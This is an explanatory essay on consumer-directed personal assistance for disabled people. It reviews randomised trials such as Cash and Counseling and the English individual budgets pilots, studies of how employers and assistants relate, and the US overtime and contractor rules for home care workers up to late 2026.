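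The health results were reassuring. Younger people with the allowance had fewer bedsores and less trouble with shortness of breath. On most other measures, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out changes in rare accidents. Among younger people, it could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points in a problem that affects one person in ten. Only one or two people in a hundred reported an injury while a paid helper was assisting them, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large relative increase. Many of the older people also had nurse-supervised help from a second programme, which may have protected them.

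A bigger worry is that relatives or other proxies gave 71 percent of the follow-up interviews about older people and 29 percent of those about younger people. Some of these proxies were also paid helpers, who were unlikely to tell an interviewer that they neglected the person in their care, so the researchers did not ask them about satisfaction or unmet needs. This was sensible, but it excluded 24 percent of the allowance group and only 3 percent of the agency group from those questions, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

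Foster and colleagues compared people who answered for themselves with people whose unpaid proxies answered for them. Satisfaction with care and with life improved in both groups, but unmet needs fell only among people who answered for themselves. The reduction in unmet needs is therefore less certain than the rise in satisfaction, and may not extend to people with more severe impairments.

Participants also inevitably knew which group they were in. Those who had hoped for an allowance and did not get one may have judged their agency more harshly. Disappointment alone seems unlikely to double reports of neglect, but it may have increased them somewhat.

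### New Jersey and Florida

Results in the other two trials were mostly similar to those in Arkansas. In New Jersey, 38 percent of younger adults offered an allowance were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 21 percent of those with agencies. In Florida, the figures were 64 and 50 percent. Carlson and colleagues found no health measure on which the allowance group did worse in any of the three states.

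Older people in Florida were the exception. Their satisfaction with paid help did not clearly improve, probably because only 42 percent of those offered an allowance ever received one. Many decided they were content with their existing services. But Brown and colleagues also report that counselors were unsure how much to help with the spending plan, because the programme stressed users' control. The counselors thought anyone who needed a lot of help to write a plan would probably not manage their own care, so they did not give such people all the help they needed. In Arkansas the state told counselors to have the plan finished within 45 days, and most people had their money by the third month.

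The Florida counselors seem to have mistaken a practical skill, writing a budget, for the ability to direct one's help.

### What it cost

Cash and Counseling did not save money at first. *The Effect of Cash and Counseling on Medicaid and Medicare Costs* (Dale and Brown, 2005) found that Arkansas spent $4,605 per person on personal care for the allowance group in the first year, about twice the $2,349 it spent for the agency group.

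Most of this gap arose because agencies failed to deliver the care the state had authorised. Workers were scarce, and nearly a quarter of the agency group received no paid personal care. The rest received only 68 percent of the hours in their plans, so the group as a whole got about half of its authorised hours. People with an allowance could avoid the shortage by paying a relative or neighbour who would never have worked for an agency. It would be odd to count the gap against the programme, since the agency system was cheaper largely because people went without help.

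The allowance group used less of other services, particularly nursing homes, so its total Medicaid costs were only $1,531 (about 15 percent) higher in the first year. In the second year the gap shrank to $500, which could have been due to chance, though this figure covers only people who enrolled early. Randall Brown, one of the researchers, later told State Health Watch's *Fiscal Fitness* that over three years the allowance group was less likely to enter a nursing home. The difference in nursing-home costs was sizable but not statistically significant.

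There was no similar improvement in New Jersey and Florida. New Jersey's total costs were $861 a person higher in the first year and $2,379 higher in the second. Florida's were $2,718 higher in the second year. Florida's counselors often raised the number of hours when helping someone write a spending plan, and people with agencies had no similar opportunity. Dale and Brown suggest using independent assessors who do not know which kind of service a person has. That should make the comparison fairer, though some people might also lose hours they need.

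### California and England

California ran both models inside one large programme, which makes it useful for comparing them. Benjamin, Matthias and Franke surveyed 1,095 clients by telephone for *Comparing consumer-directed and agency models for providing supportive services at home* (2000). According to the health department's summary of the study, clients who directed their own help did significantly better than agency clients on six of fourteen measures and worse on none. The advantages were in satisfaction, quality of life and what the researchers called empowerment.

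Only twelve counties offered both models, and case managers, rather than random assignment, decided who got which. They tended to send people with extensive needs to consumer direction, because it was cheaper by the hour, and people who might struggle to find a worker to agencies. As a result, self-directing clients averaged 28 paid hours a week and agency clients only 10. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but could not adjust for those they had not measured. They also had to leave out people with severe cognitive impairments, who could not answer a telephone survey.

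*Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (Glendinning, Challis and colleagues, 2008) is the main evidence from England. It covers a trial in thirteen local authorities between November 2005 and December 2007. Researchers randomly assigned people either to be offered an individual budget or to keep their existing support, and interviewed both groups six months later. People with a budget were more likely to feel in control of their daily lives. Physically disabled adults were more satisfied with their help, and people with mental health problems reported a better quality of life.

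Older people did worse. Moran and colleagues found that those with individual budgets had more psychological ill-health and lower well-being, and rated their own health as poorer, than those with conventional services. In interviews, older people liked having the same worker each time and being able to reward relatives who helped them, but they were anxious about organising their own support and managing the money. Most of the budget went on basic personal care, leaving little for the outings that were supposed to be one of the attractions.

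Six months is a short time, and delays in the pilots may have made it shorter still. Many people had probably done most of the worrying but seen few of the benefits when they were interviewed. Even so, the comparison was randomised, and the result should make anyone cautious about pressing older people to take a budget. It does not show that they are better off when someone else decides for them. Older people gained from the allowance in Arkansas, where half of them had a representative, nearly everyone had a bookkeeper, and most hired someone they already knew. The contrast suggests that the administrative burden caused the harm in England, though the two schemes differed in too many ways to be sure.

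### Separating direction from cash and relatives

Systematic reviews have not settled the matter. *Individualized funding interventions to improve health and social care outcomes* (Fleming, McGilloway and colleagues, 2019) searched more than 82,000 titles and found 73 relevant studies, only seven of which had usable numbers. All five studies that measured satisfaction favoured individual funding. Of the four that measured quality of life, two favoured it and two found no difference. Most of the seven had a high or unclear risk of bias. The reviewers still urged funders to move from scepticism towards "opportunity and enthusiasm", which is stronger than their evidence supports, except perhaps on satisfaction.

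Most people in these studies had chosen to take part. Only 6 to 10 percent of eligible adults joined Cash and Counseling, so its results apply to people who want to manage their own help. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a state required everyone to do so.

A more basic difficulty is that the allowance changed several things at once. Suppose a woman in Arkansas has been relying on an agency that sends someone two days out of three. She gets the allowance and hires her daughter, who was already helping her without pay. Now she has more paid hours, a helper she trusts, a little more money in the family, and the authority to decide what gets done and when. If she tells an interviewer that she is much happier, any of these could be the reason. *A systematic review of different models of home and community care services* makes a similar point about the budget, noting that people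 in the comparison groups may not have received services of the same value.

Some findings suggest that extra money and paid relatives don't fully explain the higher satisfaction. Among people receiving paid help, Foster and colleagues found that those in the allowance group were still more satisfied. *The Effect of Consumer Direction on Personal Assistance Received in Arkansas* (Dale, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports that younger people with the allowance received fewer total hours of help, paid and unpaid, but were more content. They were also more likely to get help outside office hours and to buy equipment or adapt their homes. In California, the advantage of consumer direction remained after the researchers controlled for whether the worker was a relative.

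A trial of direction by itself would give both groups the same budget and pool of assistants, and vary only who set the tasks and times. None of these studies did that. For some older people, a representative made most of the decisions. In those cases the trial compared a relative's direction with an agency's, and the disabled person may have directed very little.

The figures on unwanted help are a further reason for caution. In Arkansas, about four in ten younger people and a third of older people said their paid helpers at least sometimes gave help they did not want, and the allowance made no difference. If being the employer changed how helpers behaved, one would expect the allowance to reduce unwanted help. Perhaps it did not because so many of the employees were relatives, and it can be harder to tell a daughter than a stranger not to help with buttons.

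## Working as someone's "arms and legs"

Disabled employers often call a good assistant their "arms and legs" or "hands and feet", meaning that the employer makes the decisions and the assistant physically carries them out. Anyone who has had a helper talk over them can see why this arrangement is appealing.

For a long time, researchers rarely asked personal assistants about their experience of the work. The British scholar Clare Ungerson raised this problem in the 1990s, and Christensen (2013) was still raising it some twenty years later in *Is the care worker perspective still overlooked in disability research?* The existing studies are mostly small, but they agree that the work takes much more thought than the phrase "arms and legs" suggests.

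### "Hands and feet" in Norway

For *Care parading as service* (2019), Neumann and Gundersen interviewed eleven disabled employers and six assistants in Norway. Many of the employers wanted "service" instead of care, and their ideal assistant was invisible and silent. One woman's reason was that care workers had scarred her deeply, and she asked why they raise the pitch of their voice as if talking to a child. Another disliked assistants who followed her around asking if she needed anything.

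An employer called Roger said that a good assistant was his arms and feet and nothing more, since he had a head of his own. If he woke up on a Monday and didn't feel like going to work, he wouldn't go, and the assistant had no say in it.

Another employer was one of a group of friends who took turns looking after a seriously ill friend in hospital. She could take her turn because her assistant came into the room and did what the employer would have done herself. She saw her friend's comfort as her own responsibility, and the assistant as her hands and feet. The metaphor describes something valuable here, because the arrangement let her look after her friend as the others did.

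Working as someone's "arms and legs" also affects who gets the credit. One assistant always cooked when her employer had guests. The employer chose the menu, and the guests praised the employer for the food. But once the employer asked the assistant what to serve for dessert, and she suggested something and made it. When the guests said it was good, the employer told them who had made it. In that household, credit seems to have gone to whoever chose the dish, not whoever cooked it. The rule is coherent, but under it guests never compliment a cook for preparing someone else's menu well.

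The metaphor works less well when the assistant has to act without instructions. One employer was going through a separation when her ex-husband visited, and the assistant served him coffee to be nice. The employer felt that the assistant had crossed a line by acting as hostess, and explained this to her afterwards. Neumann and Gundersen suggest that the assistant may have seen it as helping out a colleague, or as looking after a visitor the way a secretary would.

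Most employers would probably be happy to let an assistant offer a visitor coffee. This visitor was different, but the assistant could only have known that by thinking about her employer's marriage. An assistant who acted only as her employer's hands would not have poured the coffee, but she would not have known why she shouldn't, either.

Only one of the six assistants said outright that her employer treated her badly. The employer had lent her, without asking, to a friend who wanted company at the swimming hall. She also mowed a neighbour's lawn during working hours, and did housework on Friday nights while the family ate dinner and watched television. She felt "pimped out". The employer should have asked her before sending her to work for someone else, because an assistant has agreed to work for a particular person. The tasks themselves may have been reasonable, since people often do favours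 for friends and neighbours, and a disabled person might want an assistant's help to do the same.

The other interviewees mostly didn't complain about the metaphor. Neumann and Gundersen acknowledge that the criticism of it is largely their own, and that they identified more easily with the assistants, all young women, than with the employers. They also recruited some of their interviewees through disability organisations. The main one, Uloba, trains assistants in the movement's ideas, and it had trained the assistant who cheerfully placed herself at the bottom of a "power pyramid". So the study shows that some people are content to work this way, but not how many. Whether employers should want invisible assistants is a separate moral question.

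### Reading another person's body

One of the Norwegian assistants helped her employer to eat. At first she had to work out how much food would stay on the fork, and to remember that her employer's mouth was much smaller than her own. They eventually settled into a rhythm of one bite each. She could often tell that her employer was hungry, thirsty or needed the toilet before her employer mentioned it, and she knew that a twitch of the mouth meant her employer wanted more to drink.

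The twitch had become a very short instruction. The assistant had learned to read it as a signal of what her employer wanted at that moment, and she credited her employer's training for this. The hovering helpers that other employers complained about also acted before anyone asked, but they were guessing at what someone might need.

An assistant may mistake a meaningless twitch for a request for a drink. If she is confident that she can read her employer, she may stop checking, and a drink is harder to refuse once it is at your lips. She can avoid most of this risk by lifting the glass and waiting a second before she tips it.

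Neumann and Gundersen conclude that "hands and feet" is a poor metaphor for such work, and they are right that it describes the skill involved poorly. Roger could reply that he meant his assistant should not decide whether he goes to work, and that he wasn't describing the job. A very perceptive assistant can respect that as well as a clumsy one.

### Present but unnoticed at the office

At home an assistant can usually chat and be herself. This is harder in an office, because colleagues may suspect the assistant is really doing the disabled person's job. For *They Exist but They Don't Exist* (2022), Maddison, Brooks and colleagues interviewed 15 disabled workers and 17 workplace assistants, mainly in England. The title comes from a disabled worker's description of assistants at work.

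The assistants took notes, made photocopies, drove and sometimes gave personal care. In meetings they tried to go unnoticed by sitting a little behind the table, dressing more casually than their employers and staying out of the introductions. Rhys (the researchers changed all the names) never introduced his assistants to anyone. If a colleague spoke to the assistant instead of to him, he wanted the assistant to turn away silently, however rude it felt, so that the colleague would have to talk to him. Ed Roberts might have welcomed this in those Berkeley restaurants, but it is a lot to expect of an assistant.

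Most employers were less strict. Joel wanted his assistants to join in conversations and offer ideas. But if a colleague said something an assistant found objectionable, the assistant had to let it pass and talk to Joel later, because a challenge would reflect on him. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's own feelings like this as part of a paid job.

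The assistants differed in how they felt about being unnoticed. Clare compared herself to a waiter in a high-class restaurant. Matt knew more about his employer's creative field than his employer did, but kept quiet in front of other people and gave feedback in private. He thought that if people noticed him, he was probably doing the job badly. Jody found it horrible when colleagues behaved as if she weren't a human being. Assistants who saw their invisibility as a way to strengthen the disabled person's position tended to take it as a sign of success. Seeing it this way may have made the job easier to bear, or people who didn't mind the job may have found this view easier to accept.

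In private, many of these pairs worked differently. *Two Jobs in One Day* (Graham, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) draws on the same interviews and four more with managers. It describes assistants who were a practical resource in one meeting, the employer's representative in the next, and a colleague once the two were alone. Several employers used their assistants as a sounding board after meetings, so even an assistant who was not allowed to speak had to follow everything. The man who said that assistants "don't exist" also made a point of calling his own assistant a colleague, because he disliked the "slave mentality" of some other employers. His assistant said the job would have been terribly boring otherwise, and that it had become one of the best she'd had.

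So in some offices, "arms and legs" was partly an act that the employer and the assistant both worked to put on for everyone else. The "two jobs" in the title are the employer's own job and the job of managing the assistant, which includes briefing them, correcting mistakes and smoothing things over with colleagues. Line managers rarely noticed the second job, and some organisations wouldn't even give the assistant a swipe card.

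In thirteen cases the researchers heard from both the disabled worker and the assistant, which let them compare the two accounts but may also have made people more careful about what they said. The researchers recruited largely through disability networks and employers committed to inclusion, and they did not include anyone with a cognitive impairment.

### Staff, paid friends or family

*Metaphors to Work By* (Shakespeare, Stöckl and Porter, 2018) reports on interviews with 30 employers and 28 assistants in Britain. Three of the employers were mothers who managed assistants for a disabled son or daughter. The researchers studied the comparisons people used to describe the relationships, because people were not consistent enough for the researchers to sort the relationships into types as they had hoped. Interviewees described assistants as extensions of the employer's body, staff, colleagues,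 professionals, paid friends and family. One man called his assistants "arms and legs" and also said they were friends in the way work colleagues can be.

Another employer rejected the phrase because his assistant was a human being and deserved respect. Some assistants didn't mind a humble role, and one was happy to call himself a servant, "but a friendly one". Another resented being treated as a servant, and said that if her employer wanted that, she would do what she was told "and nothing more". This is a practical reason to be careful with the metaphor, since an employer who insists on having only arms and legs may lose the assistant's judgment.

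Many people spoke of paid friends. One woman hired a neighbour who had been her friend for twenty years and was already helping her. Another wanted someone to take her out and do nice things, and said of her assistant, "she is my friend, but she's not my friend". Employers tended to talk about friendship, while assistants talked about friendliness. The researchers suggest this is because employers have little choice about sharing their homes and private lives, but assistants can decide how much of themselves to share.

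The same team developed this point in *Performance management* (Porter, Shakespeare and Stöckl, 2019), using ideas from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Some assistants are "team members" who have a personal stake in how things go for the employer. Others are "non-persons", Goffman's term for people, such as domestic staff, who are present but whom nobody treats as full participants. Both see the employer in private, but a non-person reveals little in return. Many employers said that formal relationships were neither possible nor desirable. One said she needed to relax in her own home and couldn't act like an employer all the time.

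Karen Christensen, a sociologist who compared Norway and the United Kingdom, describes three types of relationship:

- **master and servant**, in which one person dominates, and either the employer or the assistant can be the master;
- **solidarity**, in which the two have a strong emotional bond, which can become a burden to both;
- **professional friendship**, in which they are friendly but keep to clear expectations about the job.

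*Towards sustainable hybrid relationships in cash-for-care systems* (2012) suggests that the British system tends to produce relationships based on domination or strong emotion, and the Norwegian system more professional ones. In Britain the disabled person usually employs the assistant alone, while in Norway a user-led organisation often helps with the employment. This difference plausibly explains the pattern, since an organisation can settle what the job involves before the two people argue about it. But in Norway, Neumann and Gundersen met only one assistant who described a professional friendship, and many employers who wanted someone invisible. Neither study can show how common each type of relationship is in either country.

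A warm relationship isn't always better. *Towards solidarity* (Guldvik, Christensen and Larsson, 2014), a review of Scandinavian research, reports Falch's finding that assistants gained energy and meaning when the two people behaved as friends, but also when each treated the other as a means to an end. Anger and frustration arose when the employer was an active person and treated the assistant as an object or a "robot". Shakespeare and colleagues likewise found that every kind of relationship could work well. Problems could arise from what they call "mixed metaphors", such as when one person expects a friend and the other expects a worker who is seen and not heard.

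### From annoyance to accusation

All 58 people in the British study had experienced trouble with an employer or an assistant. *Trouble in Direct Payment Personal Assistance Relationships* (Porter, Shakespeare and Stöckl, 2021) divides this trouble into three kinds. One is practical trouble, which is about how someone does or manages the work. One assistant, who had previously worked in a care home, was upset that her employer kept bleach under the sink instead of in a locked cupboard. Another assistant worked for a man whose mother phoned at lunchtime to check how the food was arranged on the plate.

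Personal trouble comes from a clash of personalities or values. A devoutly Catholic assistant found out she was driving her employer to appointments with sex workers. She objected, the argument became personal, and the employer dismissed her. "Proximal" trouble comes from spending too much time together. One employer kept adding hours for the same assistant, first in the morning and evening, then early in the morning and late at night. The employer became increasingly critical of the assistant's work, and the assistant eventually left.

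Porter and colleagues use a theory by the sociologists Robert Emerson and Sheldon Messinger to explain why some trouble stays small. At first people treat a problem as a nuisance, a mistake or a difference in habits, and they put up with it or ask for a change. If this keeps failing, or if the other person's behaviour seems to reveal a bad character, they begin to see the problem as a moral offence. "He forgot" becomes "he doesn't respect me", and annoyance turns into anger or humiliation. By then they usually want to end the relationship rather than repair it.

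One employer had an assistant who put off odd jobs until the next day. He called the man a procrastinator but liked him, and didn't much mind as long as the man did his main job. Another employer went to the cinema with his assistant and offered her a choice of *Fifty Shades of Grey* or *Birdman*. She refused to watch *Fifty Shades*, and he gave in. For days afterwards he wondered whether he should be letting an assistant choose what he watched. He blamed himself more than her, but the resentment stayed. He had the formal authority that the movement had fought for, but found it too awkward to use with someone he liked.

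Closeness can make a later quarrel much worse. One assistant had helped an employer devotedly for years, including with raising her son. The employer then hired the assistant's former partner, though she knew the two had separated bitterly. The assistant felt that her employer had chosen him over her, and she could not go on working there. An agency worker might have seen the hire as only an awkward staffing decision.

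Not every accusation is a misunderstanding, of course. Another employer called the police because her assistant had stolen from her and her children.

We have only one side of these stories because the ethics committee did not allow the researchers to interview an employer and an assistant who worked together. We don't know, for example, what the assistant thought had happened at the cinema. The researchers found the employers through user-led organisations, and all of them were employing assistants at the time, so the study missed people who had given up managing assistants. It also left out people with learning disabilities.

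### What assistants find hard

Ahlström and Wadensten (2012), in *Enjoying Work or Burdened by it?*, interviewed 30 assistants in Sweden about stress. Most of them found the work meaningful and were fairly satisfied with it. The researchers still found seven sources of stress:

- too little knowledge or training;
- loneliness and a lack of colleagues;
- embarrassing or physically difficult situations;
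- problems with the employer;
- little control over an unpredictable day;
- mental strain and boredom;
- too much responsibility and overtime.

Assistants complained of both boredom and too much responsibility. Some felt that they were only "tools" and shouldn't take any initiative. But they also worked alone, sometimes with equipment for lifting people or sucking out phlegm, which had to work. An assistant may spend a whole afternoon waiting for instructions and then have to deal with an emergency without help.

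All 30 assistants wanted more knowledge. The movement would be suspicious of some of these requests, such as wanting to know which food would be best for the employer, who can decide what to eat. But an assistant who wants to know how to help someone up after a fall isn't trying to take over.

Each employer chose which assistant the researchers could contact, and probably didn't choose one they were quarrelling with, so the interviews may understate the problems. Also, 23 of the 30 assistants had a background in care and may have found it harder than others to take orders.

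*Personal Assistants* (Guldvik, 2003) reports the largest study, a Norwegian survey. Guldvik sent a questionnaire to 680 assistants, about half of those known in the country, and about 70 percent replied. Four in five respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with the job.

Guldvik then picked out two small groups with different motives. The 36 "humanists" wanted to work with people and in social care. The 24 "pragmatists" needed paid work that they could combine with something else, often their studies. Among the pragmatists, 92 percent said that the user decided which tasks they did, compared with 69 percent of the humanists. The pragmatists were close to the movement's ideal assistant, and Guldvik compares their attitude to a waiter's. But it was they, rather than the humanists, who tended to find their employers "bossy". Even people who expect to take orders seem to want some say in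 their work. The groups are so small, though, that these differences are only suggestive.

In both groups, about one in six felt that the user's control reduced their own say at work. About one in five had the opposite problem, an employer who was too passive. The "arms and legs" ideal does not help those assistants, because it depends on the employer giving instructions.

Employers also have to manage their feelings. *Struggling for epistemic and emotional justice* (2025) is one family's account, written by Lill Hultman and her daughter Maya, who uses personal assistance in Sweden. They point out that assistants do their emotional labour during working hours, while users and their families do similar work all day. People who depend on someone's help can find it harder to show anger or sadness.

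### Preventing trouble

The studies suggest several ways to prevent trouble, though none tested whether they work. The simplest is to talk about the job early. Graham and colleagues recommend that a disabled worker, the assistant and the line manager discuss the assistant's tasks, how colleagues should treat the assistant, and what to do when something goes wrong. At home, an employer could say on the first day whether she wants company at meals and whether the assistant should answer the door. Nobody would think to mention the ex-husband, so employers will still have to explain some things afterwards, preferably in private and before they get angry.

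Employers can also choose people who want the same kind of relationship they do. Guldvik suggests pairing pragmatists with employers who want firm control, and humanists with employers who want a stable, close relationship. This makes sense, but her survey covered only assistants, and she took the types of employer from earlier research. Her suggestion also assumes there are enough applicants to choose from. Porter and colleagues add that a trial period can show whether two people get along.

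Hiring several assistants can keep an employer and an assistant from irritating each other. One British employer had once wanted a single assistant, but found that it became difficult after two or three days with the same person, and now preferred four or five. However, an assistant who comes one day a week will take longer to learn the employer's cues, such as a twitch of the mouth.

The Swedish assistants relied most on talking to other assistants, at work meetings, by telephone or for a few minutes between shifts. Some wanted to meet without the employer present, but an employer might well object to her staff discussing her body and habits behind her back. The employer and assistants could agree in advance on what is private and still leave the assistants free to talk about lifting techniques or how tired they are.

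Some disputes between employer and assistant may need an outside mediator. Guldvik and colleagues propose a third party, for example from a trade union or the local authority. This would give the assistant someone other than her employer to complain to. Employers may worry that the mediator would start to supervise them, as professionals used to do. They would have less to fear if the mediator dealt with the assistant's treatment and working conditions, and had no say in what the employer eats or when she goes to bed.

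## Paying, scheduling and dismissing assistants fairly

Pay disputes are harder for a mediator to settle than quarrels about an insult or a muddled rota, because the disabled employer may agree that the assistant deserves more but have no more money to offer. A public scheme usually sets the budget, and in the United States many users qualify for help through Medicaid because they are poor themselves. Their assistants are not much better off. Littler (2025), a law firm that represents employers, gives the median wage of home care aides as $16.12 an hour in 2023. That comes to about $33,500 a year for someone with full-time work, which many assistants don't have.

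Under Ratzka's definition of personal assistance, the disabled person decides when the assistant works, what she does and whether she keeps the job. These are also powers over her livelihood. Suppose a man needs help from seven to nine in the morning and from nine to eleven at night. He pays for four hours, but his assistant's day lasts sixteen. If he decides to get up at ten on Saturdays, he is using the control the movement fought for, and she has to rearrange her childcare. If he spends a month in hospital, the scheme may stop paying for help at home, and she loses a month's wages through nobody's fault.

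Dismissal is the hardest case. Nobody should have to let a person they distrust wash them while a tribunal considers whether the distrust is reasonable. But an assistant can lose her income because of a personality clash in which she did nothing wrong. Her work in the disabled person's home and her pay usually end together, but they can be treated separately. The movement's arguments show that the disabled person must be able to end the assistant's visits quickly, but not that she should bear the whole financial loss.

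### Overtime law from 1974 to 2016

The dispute in the United States has mostly been about overtime. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages, sets a minimum wage and requires employers to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week. Judge Jane Stranch sets out the history of the Act's exceptions in a federal appeals court ruling, *U.S. Dep't of Labor v. Americare Healthcare Services* (6th Cir. 2026).

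In 1974 Congress extended the Fair Labor Standards Act to domestic workers, with two exemptions. People who provided "companionship services" to someone unable to care for themselves got neither the minimum wage nor overtime, and domestic workers who lived in the household got no overtime. In 1975 the Department of Labor let agencies, as well as families, use both exemptions. This affected few people at the time, because most professional caregivers worked in nursing homes. Home care had become a large industry by 2007, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule against a home care worker's challenge.

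The Department of Labor (2013) reversed its position and, from 2015, limited both exemptions to the individual, family or household receiving the help, so agencies and other third parties could no longer use them. It also narrowed the definition of companionship so that an assistant could spend no more than a fifth of her hours on practical care. Most personal assistants spend far more than that on washing, dressing and cooking, so even a disabled person who employed one directly would usually owe overtime, unless the assistant lived in. A state or agency that shared enough control to count as a joint employer owed overtime whether or not the user did.

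ADAPT, a disability group known for direct action, and the National Council on Independent Living objected to the rule. They feared that states would keep budgets the same and forbid assistants to work more than 40 hours, so that people who needed a lot of help would lose assistants they had trained, or end up in nursing homes. They did not argue that assistants deserved low pay. Other disabled employers supported the rule, including members of Hand in Hand, a network of people who employ domestic workers. They thought low pay was already driving good assistants away.

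The fear of caps on hours was reasonable. California agreed to pay overtime but limited assistants who worked for more than one person to 66 hours a week, and some other states set lower limits.

But the objectors' position is hard to reconcile with the movement's own ideas. The companionship exemption covers helpers of people who cannot care for themselves, a description the movement rejected for its members. Ratzka also compared disabled employers to factory owners, who have to pay overtime.

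Home care companies also challenged the rule and lost. An appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2015, and Spinola and Deloach report in *Supreme Court Declines Review of D.C. Circuit’s Decision* that the Supreme Court declined in June 2016 to hear the case.

### The attempt to reverse the rule

On 2 July 2025 the Department of Labor proposed going back to the 1975 rules. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Addressing the FLSA’s Exemption of Employees* (2025) said that the 2013 rule might not be the best reading of the law and that it discouraged companionship services by making them more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *DOL Halts Enforcement of Home Care Minimum Wage, OT Protections* (2025) reported that on 25 July the department told its investigators to stop enforcing the 2013 rule. According to Littler, investigators could not open new investigations of agencies that claimed the exemptions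 or continue existing ones.

The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, backed the proposal in *Advocacy Supports DOL’s Rescission of Companion Care Rule* (2025). It had argued since 2012 that the Department of Labor underestimated the rule's cost to small firms. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy organisation for care workers, urged the department to withdraw the proposal, and ACLU (2025) objected that it would set millions of paid caregivers back fifty years. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit services for older people, also asked for withdrawal, even though employers it represents stood to save money.

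In July 2026 the department's list of planned rules put the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to the National Law Review's *DOL's Wage and Hour Division Includes 8 Proposed Rules* (2026), but by early December the department had not issued a final rule. The 2013 rule is therefore still the law, though the federal government isn't enforcing it for now. Assistants can sue agencies under it themselves, although few people earning $16 an hour can easily pay a lawyer. Many states also have their own wage laws.

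### The Sixth Circuit's ruling

Courts have continued to uphold the 2013 rule in cases that began before the halt. In January 2026, another appeals court left an agency owing its workers nearly $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Home Health Care Company Stuck With $1.1 Million Wage Case Loss* (2026). The Sixth Circuit's ruling came on 1 April.

Americare, an agency in Ohio, served mainly Nepali families who were unlikely to accept help from anyone but a close relative. At least 95 percent of its workers looked after their own family members, and all of its workers lived with their clients. For about a year the agency paid no overtime. It then began paying it, but adjusted each worker's base rate so that the worker's average hourly pay stayed the same regardless of hours worked.

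Suppose the agency wants to pay $14 an hour for a 56-hour week, or $784. It can set the basic rate at $12.25 and pay 40 hours at that rate and 16 hours at time and a half, which also comes to $784. The worker's payslip shows overtime, but she earns no more than she would at a flat $14 an hour.

Americare argued that the department had no power to take the exemptions away from agencies. The court disagreed, because Congress had expressly told the department to define and limit the terms of the companionship exemption. The decision left a $15 million judgment in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL's $15 Million Victory in Home-Care Wage Case Survives Appeal* (2026). The company then got an extension until 9 November to seek a further appeal, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Americare Healthcare Services, Inc., et al., Applicants v. Department of Labor* (2026).

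The ruling is less of a victory for assistants than it looks. If Congress left the choice to the department, the department can probably choose differently, provided it explains itself reasonably. The court held that an agency changing course needs good reasons but doesn't have to prove them better than the old ones. The ruling does weaken the department's claim that the 2013 rule misreads the law, which leaves cost as its main argument. (The department's own lawyers had defended the rule in court in December 2025, five months after it proposed to repeal it.)

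Only Congress could settle the matter for longer. In March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Patty Murray introduced a bill that would write minimum wage and overtime protections for home care workers into statute.

### The contractor rule

These protections cover only employees, so an agency can also try to avoid their cost by treating its workers as independent contractors. On 23 November 2026 the Department of Labor published a final rule on how to distinguish the two, to take effect on 22 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 rule with one close to the 2021 version. The department's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) applies an "economic reality" test of whether a worker is in business for herself or depends on an employer for work.

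A personal assistant should easily qualify as an employee under this test. Someone else sets her hours, trains her and can dismiss her, and she can earn more only by working longer. The more fully a disabled person directs the work, the less the assistant looks like an independent business.

In *A New Federal Rule Will Further Undercut Home Care Workers’ Labor Rights*, McDonald (2026) reports that some agencies already make workers sign contractor agreements to get the job, and expects the rule to make this easier. PHI (2026) estimates that a misclassified worker loses between $7,719 and $10,963 a year in wages and benefits. Some of the protections McDonald lists, such as unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries, depend mainly on state law, which the new rule doesn't override. But an assistant who has signed the agreement and then hurts her back lifting someone may not know that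 she could still qualify for compensation.

### What overtime does to a full-time budget

Most users need far less help than this, but the conflict is easiest to see for someone who needs an assistant all the time. Suppose a woman on a ventilator needs help for all 168 hours of the week, and her scheme pays $18 an hour. Her budget is:

168 hours × $18 = $3,024

She has three assistants, who work 56 hours each. If she has to pay time and a half after 40 hours, each of them works 16 overtime hours at an extra $9 an hour. The additional cost is:

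3 assistants × 16 hours × $9 = $432

If the scheme doesn't raise the budget, she can buy 120 ordinary hours for $2,160 and another 32 hours at $27 with the remaining $864, for a total of 152. She can't be left alone because she is on a ventilator, but this leaves her without an assistant for 16 hours a week.

The table compares her options. The last column shows how many hours she could buy if the budget stayed at $3,024.

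| Arrangement | Hours each | Weekly cost | Weekly pay each | Hours on the old budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, no overtime premium | 56 | $3,024 | $1,008 | 168 |
| Three assistants, time and a half | 56 | $3,456 | $1,152 | 152 |
| Four assistants, time and a half | 42 | $3,096 | $774 | about 165 |
| Five assistants, no overtime needed | 33.6 | $3,024 | $604.80 | 168 |

With five assistants she keeps all her hours and pays no premium. But she has to find two more people, who will have keys to her home, see her undressed and need to learn how the ventilator works. Training both for 20 paid hours each would cost another $720. A team of five does make it easier to cover for someone who is ill, and some employers prefer a larger team anyway.

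The original three assistants lose the most from this solution. Each goes from $1,008 a week to about $605 and may have to take a second job. Overtime law works partly by discouraging long hours, which helps workers who are exhausted but hurts those who need the money. If the woman instead keeps three assistants and accepts 152 hours, each still earns $1,008 for about five hours' less work, and only she is worse off, because she gets less assistance.

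Four assistants would cost only $72 more than the old budget. A scheme that covered this sum, or let her save it elsewhere, would avoid most of the harm. The example also treats every night hour as paid work. Federal rules let employers and employees agree to leave up to eight hours of sleep unpaid on shifts of 24 hours or longer, but that doesn't apply to a night assistant who has to stay awake.

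### Bagenstos and Graby on the source of the conflict

In the example, the woman and her assistants are dividing a sum that none of them chose. Samuel Bagenstos, an American law professor who has worked on disability rights in government and in court, builds on this point in *Disability Rights and Labor* (2016). He thinks the dispute over overtime is avoidable, because it comes from the way governments fund assistance. Disabled people and unions had clashed before, notably when unions defended jobs in institutions that the movement wanted to close.

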